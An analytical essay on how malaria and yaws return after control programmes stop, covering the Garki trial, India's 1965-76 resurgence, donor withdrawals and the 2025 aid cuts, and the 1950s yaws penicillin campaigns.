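The researchers measured malaria in Garki for 18 months before intervening. From April 1972 to October 1973, their teams sprayed the houses of 164 villages with propoxur, an insecticide they expected to work better than DDT. In 104 of these villages, they only sprayed. In 54, they also gave everyone except young infants a combination of two antimalarial drugs, sulfalene and pyrimethamine, every ten weeks. In the other six, people received the drugs every two weeks in the wet season and every ten weeks in the dry season. *Setting the scene and generating evidence for malaria elimination in Southern Mozambique* reports a total of seven rounds of spraying and either nine or 23 rounds of drugs.

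Other villages were left untreated for comparison. The researchers followed eight clusters of villages, with about 1,000 people in each, and tested residents' blood roughly every ten weeks. They ranked the clusters by the number of mosquitoes and assigned each treatment, including no treatment, to one cluster from the upper half and one from the lower. The assignment was not random, but the four groups had very similar levels of infection before the spraying began.

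| Treatment, April 1972 to October 1973 | Infected with *P. falciparum*, wet season 1972 | Wet season 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 47.5% |
| Spraying | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| Spraying, drugs every 10 weeks | 10.4% | 16.5% |
| Spraying, drugs every 2 weeks in the wet season | 2.4% | 4.2% |

In the wet season of 1971, 60.4% of people in the untreated villages were infected, so prevalence there fell by 17 percentage points in a year without intervention. Without these villages for comparison, researchers would have attributed a fall of that size to the insecticide. After allowing for it, Molineaux and Gramiccia calculate that spraying alone reduced prevalence to 85% of the expected level in the first year and 74% in the second.

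Garki had a great many mosquitoes, and many of them rested outdoors, away from the sprayed walls. Their capacity to transmit malaria was about a thousand times the minimum that keeps the disease going, so in the simplest model R0, which is proportional to that capacity, was about a thousand. Even the most intensive treatment therefore failed to stop transmission, although it kept prevalence between 1% and 5%. Molineaux and Gramiccia think prevalence would have stayed in that range for as long as the treatment continued.

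Treatment ended in October 1973, but the researchers kept testing the six most heavily treated villages and one untreated cluster until early 1976. In the wet season of 1974, prevalence in the treated villages was back at the level of the untreated ones. Cohen and colleagues give rounded figures for this rise, from under 5% to about 50% in about a year.

It might have risen even faster if the project had stopped giving out drugs altogether. In the wet season of 1974, staff gave four rounds of chloroquine to children under ten in these villages, and in 1974 and 1975 anyone there who reported a fever could have the drug. A later reanalysis of blood samples from the trial also supports the account of the return. *Measuring changes in transmission of neglected tropical diseases, malaria, and enteric pathogens* used children's antibodies against the parasite to show that transmission fell during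 the treatment and rose again after it, closely matching the blood tests.

### Did the treated villages overshoot?

In the treated villages, malaria prevalence across all ages did not rise above the level in the untreated villages. Among people older than about ten, however, it rebounded above that level for a time, and the excess was larger still for gametocytes, the form of the parasite that infects mosquitoes. The chloroquine given to the younger children probably kept overall prevalence from going higher.

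Molineaux and Gramiccia attribute the excess to lost immunity. After 18 months with few infections, people's bodies cleared parasites more slowly, so an infectious bite was more likely to lead to an infection that showed up in a blood test. New infections per infectious bite did increase, but part of the increase may have occurred because mosquitoes were still delivering fewer infectious bites in 1974 and 1975 than before the trial. In Garki, each infectious bite produced more new infections where bites were fewer. The changes were modest and faded with time. Molineaux and Gramiccia think it unlikely that people also lost their protection against falling ill.

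Health workers sprayed the whole of Bongo District in northern Ghana three times between 2013 and 2015, and transmission fell by more than 90%. In 2017, 32 months after the spraying ended, 41.2% of people carried *P. falciparum*, close to the 2012 level. According to *Measuring changes in Plasmodium falciparum census population size*, prevalence was higher than in 2012 among adolescents and adults, but not among children under five, because they were receiving preventive drugs each rainy season. Since the comparison is between two years in the same district, some of the increase among adolescents and adults could be due to better conditions for mosquitoes in 2017.

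In a 1961 trial in the Sokoto area of northern Nigeria, staff gave people one round of antimalarial drugs at the start of the rains. By the end of the rains, parasites were more common among them than among people in an area where staff gave no drugs. Nobody recorded which drugs people in either area bought for themselves, so lost immunity is only one possible explanation.

### Pare-Taveta and Yaoundé

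In the Pare-Taveta trial, on the border between Kenya and what is now Tanzania, spraying greatly reduced malaria between 1956 and 1959. The pilot then ended, and Cohen and colleagues report that malaria was back at its old level within three years. In Yaoundé, in the forest zone of Cameroon, spraying had produced "excellent results" before the pilot ended in 1960 and the mosquitoes recovered. Cohen and colleagues date the resurgence there to 1960–1963.

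Their review gives no prevalence figures for either place, so these two cases show less precisely than Garki how far malaria had fallen and how closely it returned to its old level. They matter because spraying alone had reduced malaria there. In Garki, drugs accounted for most of the reduction, so malaria may have returned quickly only because drugs leave the body within weeks. But the same thing happened in Yaoundé after a programme that had suppressed malaria by killing mosquitoes stopped.

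The highlands of western Kenya went through a similar sequence over the same years. Three rounds of spraying with dieldrin, another insecticide, reduced malaria prevalence to 0.5–2%. In 1957 WHO handed the costs to the local government, which ended the programme because another round would have cost as much as the district's health budget. By 1959 there had been a "striking increase" in malaria.

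### Why the return takes one to three years and then stops

Half of the people in a village can carry malaria parasites year after year only if R0 is at least 2. Since growth halts once only 1/R0 of the people are still susceptible, the share infected, p, levels off at

p = 1 − 1/R0

An R0 of 2 gives a ceiling of 50%, and an R0 of 5 gives 80%.

A calculation gives a minimum time for malaria to return. If control has reduced prevalence to 2.5%, all measures then stop, and R0 is 2, prevalence rises to 4.9% after one generation of infections, then to 9%, 17%, 28%, 40% and 48%. A generation of untreated falciparum malaria takes about 100 days, so these six generations take about 20 months. With an R0 of 5, prevalence passes 50% in two generations, or about seven months. In practice malaria returns more slowly, because the insecticide keeps working for a while and the mosquito population takes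 time to recover. The return should therefore take about one to three years.

In Garki, where R0 was far higher, the calculation would give only weeks, but the timing depended on the seasons. The treatment stopped at the end of the rains, when mosquitoes were about to become scarce, and malaria returned with the next rains. *P. malariae*, which was also common in Garki, had not regained its old level two years after the treatment stopped. It takes longer to develop in the mosquito and multiplies more slowly in people.

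Where R0 is very high, prevalence is a poor guide to the intensity of transmission. Before the trial, villages in Garki with very different numbers of infectious bites had nearly the same prevalence. In the wet season of 1974, prevalence in the formerly treated villages was already back to normal, although people there received about 0.06 infectious bites a day, about a sixth of the 0.35 they received before the trial. The formula would put the ceiling on prevalence close to 100%, but surveys found only 50% to 60% infected because microscopists miss light infections and immune adults clear their parasites quickly. Even so, every child aged one to eight tested positive at least once in the eight surveys before the treatment.

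The larger number of doublings in Sri Lanka does not show that malaria grew faster there than in Garki, because Sri Lanka's rise started from a much lower level and took about six times as long. Garki's rise in prevalence from 2.5% to 50% would be a 20-fold increase, or a little over four doublings, and it could not have gone much further because prevalence cannot exceed 100%. Sri Lanka's registered cases doubled nearly 15 times between 1963 and 1969 but still amounted to only about 5% of the island's population, so they were far from a comparable limit. A yearly case count can also exceed the population, since one person may fall ill several times.

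### Zanzibar

Zanzibar, a group of islands off the coast of Tanzania, has lost control of malaria twice, neither time because a trial ended as planned. A WHO-supported spraying programme reduced prevalence from 76% in 1957 to under 5% in 1967. President Abeid Karume then suspended it because, he said, Africans were "malaria-proof". By 1973 prevalence on Unguja, the main island, was 54%.

Karume's belief was partly true, since adults who have caught malaria many times seldom become seriously ill from it. But a child born on Unguja after spraying began would have had little chance to acquire that protection. Malaria took at most six years to return, the time between the two measurements. Cohen and colleagues write that it returned rapidly, and prevalence may have levelled off well before anyone measured it in 1973.

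In the 1980s the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) paid for a new malaria project, but ended it with about a million dollars unspent because people had come to see the project as a failure. On Pemba, Zanzibar's second-largest island, malaria prevalence was 23.2% in 1989 and over 60% in 1994.

The evidence for this second collapse is weaker. The 1989 figure comes from the project's own final report, and the 1994 figure from a study of schoolchildren. Where malaria is common, schoolchildren often have a higher prevalence than adults, so part of the difference may come from who was tested. The project had also never reduced malaria on Pemba to its 1967 level. At 23%, prevalence was already more than a third of the 1994 figure.

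Karume stopped a working programme because he thought malaria was harmless to his people, whereas the American project ended because it seemed not to be working. Yet a project that holds prevalence at 23% where it would otherwise be 60% prevents a great deal of malaria, and this effect is hard to see until the project ends.

Zanzibar later brought malaria down a third time. Smith and colleagues report that in 2009 it became the first place to formally study whether it could eliminate the disease. The study found that the cost and feasibility of staying free of malaria would depend mainly on how many infected people arrived from elsewhere. After the two earlier programmes, malaria could return without infected travellers because many people on the islands still carried the parasite when the work stopped.

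### What happened to people who had lost their immunity

The worst outcome on record was in the central highlands of Madagascar, which had been protected for much longer than Garki. Spraying and the treatment of patients kept malaria low there from 1960, and the government stopped spraying in 1980 because so little malaria was left. *Anopheles funestus*, a mosquito that breeds in rice fields, gradually re-established itself, and infected people came up from the lowlands. In the late 1980s a severe epidemic struck a population that no longer had any immunity. Cohen, Smith and colleagues, in *Holding the Line*, cite an estimate of 40,000 deaths in five years. Malaria declined again once the government resumed spraying DDT.

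In Garki the treatment lasted 18 months, and most adults had been infected throughout their lives. In the Madagascan highlands, a 20-year-old in 1980 had grown up almost without malaria. The length of protection is probably the main reason for the difference, although access to treatment must also have mattered, as it did in Sri Lanka.

Greenwood, Zongo and colleagues (2022), in *Resurgent and delayed malaria*, distinguish the return of malaria in a whole population from "delayed malaria", the extra illness that may follow when children stop receiving preventive drugs. Immunity develops first against severe malaria, then against ordinary attacks, and last and least against infection itself. A child who receives preventive drugs up to the age of five may miss the first stages of this process before the drugs stop.

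Trials of preventive malaria drugs found some rebound in the disease after children stopped taking them. Gambian children who had taken the drugs every rainy season had more attacks of malaria in the year after they stopped, and the increase was greatest among those who had taken them longest. After a single season of drugs, the increase was 12% in Burkina Faso and 9% in Mali, though the Mali figure could be due to chance. Tanzanian babies who took weekly drugs in their first year had more malaria in their second, including severe malaria. By the age of four, they had had slightly more ordinary attacks in total than untreated children but fewer severe ones. But Ugandan children who took a newer drug combination every four weeks until the age of two had less malaria than children who took it every twelve weeks, both during treatment and in the year after.

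In all three trials of seasonal drugs, the cases prevented during treatment far outnumbered the extra cases afterwards. In 1934 the British malariologist James proposed leaving young children in Africa untreated during their first attack so that they would develop immunity. The trials suggest he was wrong to put immunity ahead of protection, at least where protection lasts a few years and a sick child can get treatment afterwards. They don't show what happens after 20 years of protection, and the Madagascan epidemic is a reason for caution.

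### Ending a trial

The researchers at Garki expected malaria to come back and planned to study its return. In 1969 the outside experts who advised WHO on the project had insisted on "adequate provisions" to offset the resurgence, so the project provided chloroquine in 1974 and 1975. An internal review advised against a third year of treatment, partly because the villagers would lose more of their immunity.

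These provisions had gaps. The plan offered chloroquine for fever only to villages that had received drugs during the trial. It left out the 104 villages, with nearly 33,000 people, where teams had only sprayed, because spraying alone had reduced infection so little that people there can have lost hardly any immunity. The teams tested infants more often than other people, but left them out of the mass drug rounds until they first tested positive, because a new infection in an untreated baby shows that transmission is continuing.

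In the project's defence, the treated villages had 18 months with much less malaria, while the untreated ones got nothing. Fevers became less frequent there and infant mortality fell significantly. Malaria then returned to its usual level, apart from a temporary excess among older people. To find out what was possible, the project had also used treatment too expensive for any ordinary control programme, so WHO could not have handed it over to anyone.

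But the fall in infant mortality also makes it hard to defend how the trial ended. By October 1973 the researchers had good evidence that the treatment saved children's lives, and they stopped it on schedule. Whether that was wrong depends on what researchers owe people after a trial shows that a treatment works. If they had to continue the same treatment indefinitely, nobody could have run the Garki trial. At a minimum, it seems, they should leave people no worse off than they would have been without the trial, and the project probably did that for most of the villagers.

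Programme staff can prepare if they know when protection will end. Greenwood and colleagues suggest warning families and schoolteachers that older children may catch malaria, giving each child a new insecticide-treated net when the drugs stop, and keeping testing and treatment accessible.

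## Malaria after donors withdrew: India from 1965 and the aid cuts of 2025

The researchers at Garki chose when to end protection, but many national programmes could not, because foreign governments and United Nations agencies paid for much of their insecticide and could stop paying. India ran the largest of these programmes.

### India's rise from 100,000 cases to six million

India began a national malaria control programme in 1953 and turned it into an eradication programme in 1958. According to *Malaria resurgence in India* (Sharma and Mehrotra, 1986), the programme changed because control was going well and officials feared that mosquitoes would become resistant to insecticides. The United States supplied DDT. By 1964 malaria had disappeared from 88% of the area, and teams had made good progress spraying the rest.

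The Indian government estimated that 75 million people had malaria each year before 1953. The tables of India's statistics ministry, MoSPI, list 49,151 cases for 1961 and 99,667 for 1965. Comparing these figures overstates the fall, because the government's estimate covers everyone who fell ill, as some of the Sri Lankan totals do, while the MoSPI figures count positive blood slides. But even if staff found only one in ten cases in 1965, malaria had fallen about 75-fold.

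After the American commitment ended, according to Cohen and colleagues, India could neither buy nor make enough insecticide to replace the lost supply, and the programme was more than 30% short in 1965–66.

| Year | Reported cases | Change since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 49,151 | – |
| 1963 | 87,306 | × 1.8 |
| 1965 | 99,667 | × 1.1 |
| 1967 | 278,214 | × 2.8 |
| 1969 | 347,975 | × 1.3 |
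| 1971 | 1,322,398 | × 3.8 |
| 1973 | 1,930,273 | × 1.5 |
| 1975 | 5,166,142 | × 2.7 |
| 1976 | 6,467,215 | × 1.3 |
| 1978 | 4,144,385 | × 0.6 |

Malaria cases in India rose steeply in 1965–67, 1969–71 and 1973–75. They fell slightly in 1968 and rose by only 8% in 1972. An official who looked at either year alone could have concluded that the worst was over.

India's reported cases grew 65-fold from 1965 to 1976, doubling about every 22 months on average, or about every 26 months counting from 1961, the year with the fewest cases. This was much slower than in Sri Lanka, where cases doubled every 4.8 months on average. With a generation time of 60 days, a doubling time of 22 months implies an average Rc of only about 1.06. But the national figures are a poor guide to how fast malaria returned in any one place, because they combine many local epidemics. If cases doubled every three months in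 one district while teams had resumed spraying in a second and a third had no malaria, the total for the three would grow slowly.

Cases more than doubled from 1961 to 1964, before any recorded shortage of DDT. Some of that rise may come from better case-finding, since the programme was building up its surveillance in those years and more blood tests find more infections. If the rise was real, the shortage cannot be the whole explanation.

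The official tables list few deaths from malaria, with three in 1974, 99 in 1975 and 59 in 1976. Most infections were vivax, as in Sri Lanka, and falciparum caused about 12% of the cases in 1976.

### The rival causes

In April 1974 the health minister, Karan Singh, explained the rise in malaria to the lower house of parliament. The proceedings of the Lok Sabha (1974) record that he named insecticide resistance in certain areas as the first cause and inadequate surveillance by the state governments as the second.

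Insecticide resistance cannot have started the epidemic. Sharma and Mehrotra found that the outbreaks came before resistance was a serious problem. Malaria returned in regions where the mosquitoes were not resistant, and in towns that did not rely on insecticides for control. However, the minister was speaking nine years after the first outbreaks, and resistance had spread by then. *A historical perspective of malaria policy and control in India* (Sam, Karmakar and colleagues, 2024) describes mosquitoes across the country that survived the insecticides DDT and benzene hexachloride, so the programme had to switch to malathion. Resistance may well explain part of the epidemic's growth in the 1970s.

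Sharma and Mehrotra also reject farming as a cause. The resurgence began before India introduced high-yielding crop varieties, and it had no relationship to cotton, rice or intensive agriculture. It was reasonable to suspect farming because cotton growers use a lot of insecticide, which can make mosquitoes resistant, and rice fields hold standing water.

The shortage of DDT fits the dates better. Focal outbreaks appeared in 1965, and the programme lacked the insecticide to contain them. The shortage explains less convincingly why the outbreaks appeared. Most of the country had already passed into the consolidation or maintenance phase, in which teams no longer sprayed every house, so a missing shipment of DDT could not have removed protection there. The shortage mattered once malaria came back and officials returned large areas to the attack phase, because they then needed far more DDT than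 they had planned for and supplies had fallen.

Malaria reappeared in the cleared areas because the general health services, which Sharma and Mehrotra describe as neither adequate nor mature enough, could not take over surveillance as the eradication plan required. Infected travellers and relapses of old infections therefore led to many secondary cases. Sam and colleagues mention staff shortages and poor training and supervision. India also had too many cases to relax control. It had some 500 million people in 1965, so the reported cases came to about 0.2 per 1,000, twice WHO's 1964 limit for ending general spraying.

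The eradication programme concentrated on rural areas and left urban malaria to local authorities, which relied on pouring oil on water to kill mosquito larvae. *Anopheles stephensi*, the mosquito that has since reached Sri Lanka, thrives in towns. When staff and larvicidal oil ran short, cases rose there and malaria spread back into the countryside. The supply problems therefore went beyond DDT and beyond anything that the United States had been providing. In the southern state of Tamil Nadu, a study found that towns accounted for about 80% of cases between 1964 and 1967.

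Infection also came from areas, home to 9% of the population, where 12 to 14 years of regular spraying had never interrupted transmission. As long as people moved between these areas and the cleared districts, they would keep bringing parasites back.

Nájera and colleagues report that oil shortages in the 1970s raised the price of insecticides, and that a strong La Niña, the cool phase of the Pacific climate cycle, contributed to severe epidemics in 1975–76, particularly in the Indian subcontinent and Turkey. These events help explain India's final climb from 1.9 million to 6.5 million cases, but not its earlier rise past one million in 1971.

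This evidence suggests that malaria came back because India stopped spraying before its health services could find the remaining cases, and that the loss of American DDT turned scattered outbreaks into a national epidemic. A country with working surveillance might have managed with 30% less insecticide, since it would have known where to use it.

Indian officials knew about the epidemic. The Public Accounts Committee (1972), the parliamentary committee that audits public spending, listed the positive cases for each year from 1963 to 1967 and concluded that the programme had lost ground after 1963–64. But the information that reached the top of government was late and incomplete. The minister told parliament in 1974 that there had been almost 1.5 million cases in 1973, whereas the statistics ministry later recorded 1.93 million. India did not introduce a new national plan until 1977, about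 twelve years after the outbreaks began. Sri Lanka took about five years to detect its resurgence, whereas most of India's delay came after officials knew that cases were rising.

### How India brought cases down

The first new measure was an Urban Malaria Scheme for 131 towns, which began in 1971–72. It treated patients through hospitals, dispensaries and private doctors, and targeted mosquito larvae with chemicals and larvae-eating fish. It reached only 28 towns in its first two years and no more until 1976.

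In 1977 the government adopted a Modified Plan of Operations, which covered towns as well as the countryside and combined treatment with mosquito control. The programme also began relying on volunteers, schools and village councils to distribute drugs. Reported cases fell by 27% that year, to 4.7 million. The plan can hardly have caused the whole fall in its first year, and the end of La Niña probably helped. By 1981 there were 2.7 million cases (Public Accounts Committee, 1984). Cases took about four years to halve from their peak, roughly twice as long as they had taken to double.

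The committee was dissatisfied. It blamed complacency for the original rise in cases and worried about growing resistance to DDT. Sam and colleagues write that the plan failed to reach its target. Cases levelled off, but there were still about 2.1 million in 1992, some twenty times as many as in 1965. An official evaluation in 1985 had concluded that the reported figures greatly understated the problem.

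The malaria that remained was also more dangerous. Falciparum cases rose from 0.75 million in 1976 to 0.88 million in 1992 while the total fell by two-thirds, so their share grew from 12% to more than 40%. Treatment also became harder, and in 1982 the government adopted a policy of using other drugs in regions where chloroquine no longer cured falciparum malaria. By 2008 mosquitoes in several parts of central India were resistant to three insecticides, and in two regions to four. In the early 1960s one cheap insecticide had worked almost everywhere in India, an advantage that more spending could not restore.

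India also could not quickly replace its experts. Sharma and Mehrotra point out that the programme had no research support during the resurgence, so nobody properly understood its technical problems. The government had turned the Malaria Institute of India into a general institute for communicable diseases when malaria seemed to be declining.

Later progress again depended partly on outside money, which came from the World Bank starting in 1997 and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria starting in 2005. Rapid tests, treated nets and new drug combinations followed. In 2017, 109 of India's 678 districts had more than two malaria cases per 1,000 people a year, and by 2019 only ten did. But in 2020 India carried out 37 million fewer malaria tests than in 2019, and in 2021 it distributed none of the treated nets it had planned to.

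### Why donors stop paying

American money reached malaria programmes through direct aid to governments, such as the DDT for India, and through the Malaria Eradication Special Account, which the World Health Assembly set up in 1955 to collect public and private contributions to WHO's campaign. The two ended separately. When the United States stopped paying into the account in 1963, WHO lost most of its money for technical assistance to countries. This did not in itself cut off India's DDT, but it left programmes with less expert help just as many were entering consolidation.

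WHO had presented eradication as a temporary investment, which made it easier for donors to leave. A regional director of UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, told its board that a campaign would take four or five years, followed by three years of consolidation. Donors who began paying in the late 1950s could therefore expect to finish in the mid-1960s. WHO also gave international money only to countries that adopted its eradication goal and methods. After the World Health Assembly retreated from eradication in 1969, UNICEF and other agencies moved their support to general health programmes.

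Nájera and colleagues report that in the remaining programmes, professional staff gradually left, spraymen formed unions and became hard to lay off, and the areas that were already best protected received more money than those with the most malaria. A programme could therefore keep many employees and still lose control of the disease.

Cohen and colleagues collected several other cases in which money stopped, most of them smaller than India's.

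| Place | What ended | Malaria before | Malaria afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monrovia, Liberia | 80% of the budget, in 1948 | Hospital admissions down about 95% between 1945 and 1947 | By 1950 control no longer had any effect on transmission |
| Western Kenyan highlands | WHO support, in 1957 | 0.5–2% of people infected | "Striking increase" by 1959 |
| Swaziland | 29 of 36 staff posts, by the end of the 1960s | No longer seen as a public health problem | Epidemics with thousands of cases |
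| Thailand | Bilateral aid, in 1970 | 1.7% of blood slides positive in 1969 | 8.0% within six years |
| Indonesia | US aid, in the early 1960s | Under 6,000 cases in 1963 | 346,000 in 1973 |
| Debre Zeit, Ethiopia | USAID and WHO money, in 1974 | 1.1 cases per 1,000 people a year in 1980 | 65.9 in 1989 |

In Thailand and Swaziland, donors or governments cut funding because malaria had become rare. These examples are persuasive because the cuts did not coincide with a war or revolution that might itself have spread malaria. But when funding is cut after an unusually good year, malaria is likely to increase afterwards whatever happens to the programme. This could explain some of Thailand's nearly fivefold rise, but probably not all of it.

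Malaria control lost funding for political reasons in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Ethiopia's funding stopped after a military regime overthrew the government, and the number of houses sprayed fell from 117,040 in 1974 to 8,139 in 1985. Malaria was still rare in 1980, six years after the funding stopped, but then increased 60-fold in nine years. A change of regime can also damage clinics and displace people, so not all of this should be attributed to the donors' withdrawal.

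The difficulty in Monrovia and the Kenyan highlands was cost. The American-run campaign in Monrovia nearly emptied the hospital of malaria patients within two years, but then came to seem too expensive. The Kenyan district could not have paid for more spraying even after a longer handover. Only a cheaper method or a permanent subsidy could have kept malaria down. This problem is inherent in time-limited aid, because a donor with a deadline tends to buy the strongest measures available, leaving the recipient with a programme it could never have afforded to start.

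### The aid cuts of 2025

The United States froze most of its foreign aid in January 2025 and closed its aid agency, USAID, that July. The Global Fund's *Results Report 2026* (2026) calls the 2025 cuts in international financing "abrupt and far-reaching". Malaria programmes were already short of money. According to TRT World's *New tools against malaria save 1M lives but threats persist, WHO says*, the world spent $3.9 billion on malaria in 2024, less than half the target for 2025.

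Surveillance was among the first activities to be cut. Malaria Consortium, a British charity, writes in allAfrica's *World Malaria Day* that at least 21 countries reported cancelling or reducing key malaria activities, such as disease surveillance and programme evaluation. In that figure, a country that dropped one survey counts the same as one that dismantled its reporting. A government under financial pressure has reason to cut surveillance before drugs or nets, because patients notice at once when a clinic has no medicine.

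Regroup Playbook's *The First Disease Back* describes a new source of money, the Malaria Impact Accelerator, which the Global Fund has approved and the charity evaluator GiveWell supports. Joy Phumaphi, a former health minister of Botswana who leads the African Leaders Malaria Alliance, expects it to help some countries but not to replace the lost government budgets. She says that at least 80% of people need nets, and that even 60% coverage has become extremely difficult to sustain.

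### Forecasts

Phumaphi's alliance estimated that a 30% cut in funding could cause 146 million additional cases and nearly 400,000 additional deaths by 2030. Spread evenly over five years, that is about 29 million cases and 80,000 deaths a year, equal to roughly 10% and 13% of WHO's estimates for 2024. Regroup Playbook reports no assumption behind the estimate except the size of the cut, but the result must depend heavily on what is cut. Losing 30% of all nets would do far more harm than losing 30% of the money for conferences and consultants. The result also depends on whether governments replace some of the money.

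Most of today's malaria is in African countries where a large share of people already carry the parasite, so prevalence there cannot multiply as it did in India, which had a 65-fold rise after a 30% shortfall in DDT. A 10% increase is much smaller, but with so many cases it kills a great many people. Countries with very few cases face a risk more like India's. Panama went from a few hundred cases in 2015 to more than 10,000 in 2024. That rise came before the cuts of 2025 and so had another cause, but it shows how fast cases can grow from a low base.

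Peter Sands, the Global Fund's executive director, made a broader prediction without using a model. In *Statement by Peter Sands on the World Malaria Report 2025* (Sands, 2025), he expected the 2025 figures to show more cases and deaths and thought 2026 would be worse still unless governments acted. His organisation raises money for malaria, and he wanted donors to give more when he made the statement. That doesn't make him wrong, but his forecast is weaker evidence than a count of cases and deaths.

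### What countries have recorded

The World Malaria Report that WHO published in December 2025 covers the years up to 2024, so it describes the situation before the cuts but not their effects. WHO estimated 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, about 9 million cases more than in 2023. In slides for World Malaria Day, WHO (2026) described the global situation as stalling. Malaria Consortium's article compares the 282 million with 263 million for 2023, which makes the rise look twice as large. But the 263 million comes from the previous year's edition, and WHO has since raised its estimate for 2023 by about 10 million, which is more than the increase from 2023 to 2024. A change of a few per cent in the 2025 estimates will be hard to interpret for the same reason.

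Mozambique, Burkina Faso, Malawi and the Philippines have since published their own counts. RTP's *Mortalidade infantil recuou em Moçambique enquanto malária afetou 9,4 milhões em 2025* reports figures from Mozambique's national statistics institute. Human Progress' *Burkina Faso celebrates malaria vaccine impact* includes a passage from the vaccine alliance Gavi with figures from Burkina Faso's health minister. allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026) and Daily Tribune's *DOH targets malaria-free Philippines by 2030* (2026) report official numbers for the other two.

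| Country | Earlier count | Later count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozambique | 8.03 million (2024) | 9.46 million (2025) | +18% |
| Burkina Faso | 10.81 million (2024) | 7.33 million (2025) | −32% |
| Malawi | 2.4 million (first half of 2025) | 1.8 million (first half of 2026) | −25% |
| Philippines | Over 9,000 (2024) | About 3,900 (2026, to October) | More than halved |

Cambodia's cases also fell, by 84% in 2025, according to Quick News Africa's *Cambodia records 84% drop in malaria cases in 2025* (2026). These counts do not show a general resurgence, but they are a poor sample of the world because ministries are more eager to announce a fall than a rise.

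Of the increases, Mozambique's looks most like an effect of the cuts. Recorded deaths rose from 358 to 496, and the share of severe cases that ended in death rose from 0.54% to 0.67%, which would fit patients getting treatment later. But the country had 13.23 million cases in 2023, before the cuts, so 9.46 million is within its recent range. The weather is another possible cause. Health officials in southern Africa attribute more intense outbreaks to climate change, which lengthens the malaria transmission season, according to Africanews' *As climate shifts, malaria gains ground in southern Africa* (2026).

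The decreases also have more than one possible cause. Gavi's passage appears under a headline about the vaccine, which goes to young children. In Burkina Faso, cases fell by 39% among children under five and by 32% in the whole population, so older people must also have had far fewer recorded cases. The vaccine cannot directly explain that, but better nets, less rain or fewer tests could. Malawi's programme manager credits the nets the country handed out in 2024 and 2025, along with public awareness campaigns.

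New malaria tools are spreading while funding shrinks. WHO (2025) estimates that they prevented 170 million cases and a million deaths in 2024. Preventive drugs during the rainy season reached 54 million children that year, compared with about 0.2 million in 2012. Some of these gains may hide losses from the cuts. Resistance works against the gains, and countering it takes money. Mosquitoes in much of Africa survive the insecticide on older nets, and the newer nets, which carry two active ingredients, cost more. WHO also reports partial resistance to artemisinin, the basis of the main malaria treatments, in at least eight African countries. India faced a similar combination of resistance and tight budgets in the 1970s, when it had to buy more expensive insecticides.

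It is also early to judge the effects of the 2025 cuts. Treated nets protect people for two or three years, so those that Malawi distributed in 2024 and 2025 will still give some protection in 2027. In India, the case count had not yet tripled two years after the shortfall began, and it took six years to reach a million. Any resurgence that the cuts cause in countries that still have nets and drugs in stock would mostly come later in the decade.

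Countries record malaria deaths very differently, so death counts are not necessarily a better measure than case counts. *DRC records nearly 30,000 malaria deaths in 2025* (Boechat, 2026) reports more than 26 million infections and 29,938 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that year, or one death for about 870 cases. Mozambique recorded one for about 19,000. Malaria is unlikely to be more than twenty times as deadly in one country as in the other, so the gap must come mostly from which deaths the health services record. If a country stops paying the people who collect these reports, its recorded deaths could fall while more people die.

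Reported cases also depend on surveillance. Malaria Consortium notes that stronger surveillance can look like an increase in malaria. A quarter fewer tests would produce a decline in reported cases about as large as Malawi's even if nothing else had changed. Some parasites have lost the gene for the protein that the most common rapid tests detect, so clinics that use only those tests will miss them. To rule out a false decline, a ministry has to publish the number of tests and the share that were positive alongside the number of cases. An even better check is to test a random sample of people every few years, much as the researchers at Garki tested whole villages. These surveys are expensive and do not treat anyone, so a programme that has lost its donor is unlikely to pay for them.

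## Yaws after the mass treatment campaigns of 1952 to 1964

Yaws is easier to miss than malaria because it seldom kills anyone and mostly affects children in remote villages. Even a health service that no longer runs surveys will notice a large malaria epidemic, because people with fevers go to clinics. WHO and UNICEF reduced yaws by an estimated 95% between 1952 and 1964. Most governments then stopped looking for it, and the World Health Assembly did not respond to its return until 1978.

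Yaws is an infection with the bacterium *Treponema pallidum pertenue*, a close relative of the one that causes syphilis. It spreads when fluid from one child's sore gets into a scratch or cut on another child's skin. About three weeks later a raspberry-like lump appears, usually on the leg. The lump tends to heal by itself within a few months, and smaller sores may follow across the body. In about 10% of untreated patients the disease later destroys skin, cartilage and bone, and can deform the legs and face.

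The infection can also become latent, with no sores, so that only a blood test reveals it. Infectious sores can break out again for five to ten years. *Global epidemiology of yaws* (Mitjà, Marks and colleagues, 2015) cites an estimate of up to six latent infections for every visible case. Like the liver stage of vivax malaria, latent infections form a reservoir that health workers cannot find by examining people.

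One injection of long-acting penicillin cures yaws but does not prevent reinfection or reduce the crowding and poor hygiene that help the disease spread. A campaign that treats nearly everyone therefore removes infections without lowering R0, and once the teams leave, the growth formula applies to any infections that remain. Growth may start late because a latent infection can go for years without producing a sore.

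### The penicillin campaign

In 1936 yaws made up 63% of the infectious disease cases treated at government clinics in the Gold Coast, now Ghana, while malaria made up 20%. Asiedu, Fitzpatrick and Jannin (2014), all WHO staff, cite these figures in *Eradication of Yaws* to explain why WHO took up yaws so soon after its founding. Pilot projects with penicillin gave quick and visible results. One photographed patient's face had healed two weeks after the injection, and successes like this made villagers willing to cooperate.

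From 1952, teams went from village to village, examined people's skin and calculated what share had active yaws. That share determined who received an injection.

| Villagers with active yaws | Who received penicillin |
|---|---|
| More than 10% | Everyone |
| 5% to 10% | All children under 15, and close contacts of patients |
| Less than 5% | Patients, their households and other close contacts |

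These rules saved penicillin and time where yaws was less common, but the teams had to identify each patient's regular contacts, which is hard in a village where children all play together. Experts who met at Enugu, Nigeria, in 1955 recognised this difficulty and generally favoured treating whole villages even where fewer than 10% of people had active yaws. They considered treatment of less than 90% of active and latent infections inadequate. In parts of Nigeria, treating everyone reduced infectious cases by about 98% within a year. Indonesia, which surveyed its people repeatedly and treated only some of them, took two to three years to achieve a similar reduction.

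By 1964 the teams had worked in 46 countries, examined about 300 million people and treated more than 50 million patients and contacts. Rinaldi (2008) writes in *Yaws* that the programme treated 300 million people, but this is probably the number examined.

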